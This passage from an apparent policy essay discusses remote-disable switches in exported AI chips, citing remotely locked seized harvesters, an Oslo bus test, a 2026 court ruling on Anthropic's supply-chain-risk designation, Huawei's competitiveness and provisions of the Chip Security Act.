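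Seized farm machinery has already been disabled remotely. In spring 2022 Russian troops took machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and sent some of them to Chechnya, CNN reported. The harvesters would not start because they had been locked remotely. CNN's source said the thieves appeared to be looking for help to get around the lock, and that even selling the machines for parts would make money. Disabled accelerators would also be worth money as parts, because their memory and other components can be resold.

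Buyers react differently when the switch could be used against them. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that Yutong had remote access for software updates and could in theory stop the bus. Nobody had misused this access, and Ruter could cut it off by removing a SIM card, but it still tightened its security requirements for future purchases.

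These cases suggest that remote disabling is easiest to introduce when the owner of the chips wants protection from someone else. An American cloud company with a data centre in the Gulf might gladly hold a key that could stop its own chips after a seizure, though the host government would still object. Selling the same chip to a local company would be harder, because the switch would be meant for use against the customer.

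The US government has itself treated a supplier's influence over its product as a danger. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

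The ruling is about American procurement law and a company that sells models, so it does not bind anyone who buys chips. It also may not be final. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and a California court found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation. But foreign governments can now quote an American court in support of Castro's objection. If the Pentagon may refuse a supplier because the supplier could alter or restrict its product, a Saudi or Indian ministry can reasonably refuse a chip that needs weekly permission from the US government.

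### Whether buyers would turn to Huawei

Castro also argues that on-chip controls would make American chips less competitive. How much that would matter depends on whether buyers have other suppliers, the most obvious being Huawei.

In late 2026 Huawei had few AI chips to export, because Chinese companies wanted more than it could produce. It made far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones used more energy for the same work. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Foreign buyers also run a legal risk, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules.

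However, Huawei's chips are good enough for some important work. In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a leading one, so a country could run essential services on a modest number of Huawei's chips.

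Buyers could protect themselves against a remote switch in American chips without giving up Nvidia. Malaysia is building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Techkoll. A government with both could run the AI for its hospitals and ministries on Chinese chips and keep the American ones for large training jobs. A shutdown would then interrupt training, which may be what the authoriser wanted, but Washington would have less influence over the country because its public services wouldn't depend on American chips.

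The June version of the Chip Security Act takes this kind of competition into account. The Commerce Department would have to compare foreign chips with American ones every year. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

Huawei's present weakness is also a poor guide to how well it would compete with chips that have built-in switches. By the estimates given earlier, such chips would not displace today's until sometime between 2030 and 2034, which gives Huawei time to improve. American sellers would have to offer something in return for the switch. The best candidate is access, since a buyer that could not otherwise get advanced American chips may accept ones with a switch. The June amendment takes a step in this direction by asking the department whether it could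 relax export controls for chips that carry security mechanisms.
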